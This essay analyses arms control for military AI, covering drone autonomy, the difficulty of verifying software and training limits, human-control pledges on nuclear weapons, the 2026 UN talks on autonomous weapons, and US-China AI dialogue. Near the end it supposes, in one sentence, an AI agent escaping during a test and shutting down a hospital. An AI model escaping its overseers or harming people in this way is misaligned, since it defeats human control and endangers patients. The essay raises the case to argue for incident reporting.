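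The limits on nuclear launch and untested software work well even though outsiders can't check them, because a rival that cheated would mostly endanger itself. If China let a machine decide when to launch its missiles, the United States would be less safe but would gain nothing by doing the same.

Autonomous drones are more like Finland's mines. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres may hit its target when a piloted one would lose contact. Fibre-optic cables also defeat jamming, but they limit how far and how freely a drone can fly. An army that unilaterally gave up autonomy would therefore lose a capability it might need within days of an invasion.

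The most important question about a halt to training is whether nuclear deterrence would still protect a country that fell behind. If it would, the United States could tolerate Chinese cheating on AI, as it unknowingly tolerated Soviet cheating on biological weapons. The people who most fear superintelligence doubt that it would, so they can't draw the same reassurance from the biological weapons case. Formal models of a pause also weaken the case for acting alone, because a state needs to fear disaster much more before it gains by pausing alone against an equal rival.

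### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspection has worked well for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres while officials from the other side watched. American inspectors then spent years at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, examining any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspection worked because missiles are big, few factories make them, and a missile that has been cut in half can't be put back together.

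None of this is true of an AI model, which is a long list of numbers. A model with a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on an inexpensive portable drive. A state could delete the model in front of foreign inspectors and secretly keep a copy.

Rules about human control are harder still to verify, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval. If a country promises that a person will approve every strike, an inspector can watch a drone wait for approval in a demonstration, but engineers can load different software an hour later. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

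Inspectors could do better by examining the software itself. They could agree on an approved version, compute its hash (a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program), and compare it with the hash of the software on randomly chosen drones. If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 20 drones would find at least one of the 50 about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and inspectors who checked 60 would do so about 95% of the time.

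These figures depend on the owner not knowing which drones the inspectors will choose, or being unable to replace the software before they arrive. They also depend on the inspectors understanding the approved version, which may contain a neural network that its makers can't fully explain. To agree on a version, an army would have to show a rival the program that guides its weapons, including what that program fails to recognise.

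Biology has the same problem, which has so far prevented inspections. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research and still miss countries that cheated. Coe and Vaynman's theory, which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI, would predict that refusal.

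Large computing sites are easier to observe. An advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the power lines, transformers and cooling plant it needs. A state could try to hide a smaller site, but work that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 5,000 chips five years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

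Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out what chips are doing, which a photograph can't show. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots, while the developer kept most of its data and methods private. Inspectors would also need to know where most of the world's advanced chips were, so that nobody could train a model on a secret stockpile.

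Nobody has tried such a system between hostile states. Even if it worked, it would cover little besides the training of very large models. Once a model exists, an army can adapt it for targeting with far fewer chips and run a small version on a drone. Outsiders could therefore check a ban on training beyond a certain size most easily, but they would have the hardest time checking the limits that matter most on today's battlefields.

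### Promises about nuclear weapons and responsible use

The clearest case of a rival matching an American limit on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In October 2022, the United States declared that a human would remain involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

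The conditions above suggest that China may have agreed mainly because it did not have to give anything up. The promise also still allows AI to analyse the radar data, estimate how much time is left and recommend a response, as long as a human makes the final decision. If a president has ten minutes to decide and the software takes one minute to report an attack, he may have no practical way to check whether the report is right.

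American efforts to spread broader rules have done less well. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse it. Under it, governments should review the legality of AI weapons, test them throughout their service and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The United States gave up little by issuing it, since Directive 3000.09 already required much of the same. The February text included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed in November 2023 did not.

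The declaration was not binding, and the next American administration was less interested in such documents. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed principles, while the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves when facing adversaries.

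### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Anews reported that a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be binding, by the time the members met in Geneva for a review conference on 16 November 2026.

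Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

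They gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before. Two years is a long time for this technology, and Hegseth wants his Autonomous Warfare Command ready by October 2027, about a year before the experts' mandate runs out.

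LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. Ukraine could hardly give up its autonomous drones while Russia keeps its own. Its position makes sense if, like other states in a trust dilemma, it would accept mutual restraint but not unilateral restraint.

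InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. The landmine treaty began this way, after a 1996 protocol to the convention disappointed countries that wanted a complete ban. Such a treaty can be strict because the states most opposed to it don't join, but that also means it would bind a country like Finland without binding Russia.

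Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in June that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He instead suggested a pause in which countries would not cross technical thresholds defined by scientists, and he wanted the United States and China to discuss it, according to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. Two countries can agree more easily than 128, but each would still need a way to tell whether the other had crossed a threshold, and large computing sites would provide only part of the evidence.

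### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise described the agreement in nearly the same words, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

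The agreement restrains neither country. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that it has no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental conflict. Such measures address the security dilemma rather than the arms themselves. They can work without much trust because both sides gain from avoiding a war neither wants.

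Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

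If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But no written statement from the meeting contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. The word "major" could exclude a great deal. If a drone swarm sank one patrol boat, the side that launched it might consider the attack minor while the other side considered it the start of a war.

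The principle is also hard to reconcile with what the two militaries are doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. Hegseth wants AI agents to support decisions all the way to a strike. Liao nevertheless supports the principle, because commanders under pressure will defer to machines unless someone has defined in advance which decisions are reserved for people.

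Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details and that this was a new position for him, since he had long argued that regulation would help China. His nuclear talks in Shenzhen with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, suggest that real limits would be difficult to agree on. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. China has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and it wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. If China took the same view of AI, it would ask the United States to slow down first.

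The incident channel is more promising because it requires neither side to slow down. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) makes this case, arguing that the United States can have a security interest in such cooperation without trusting China or sharing its best models. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Without a warning, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate.

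Washington could give that warning only if it knew about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. American state laws are too slow for this, since even New York's will allow developers 72 hours to report them. A government that wanted the channel to prevent a war would therefore have a military reason to make its national AI standards stricter, whether or not its rival did the same.
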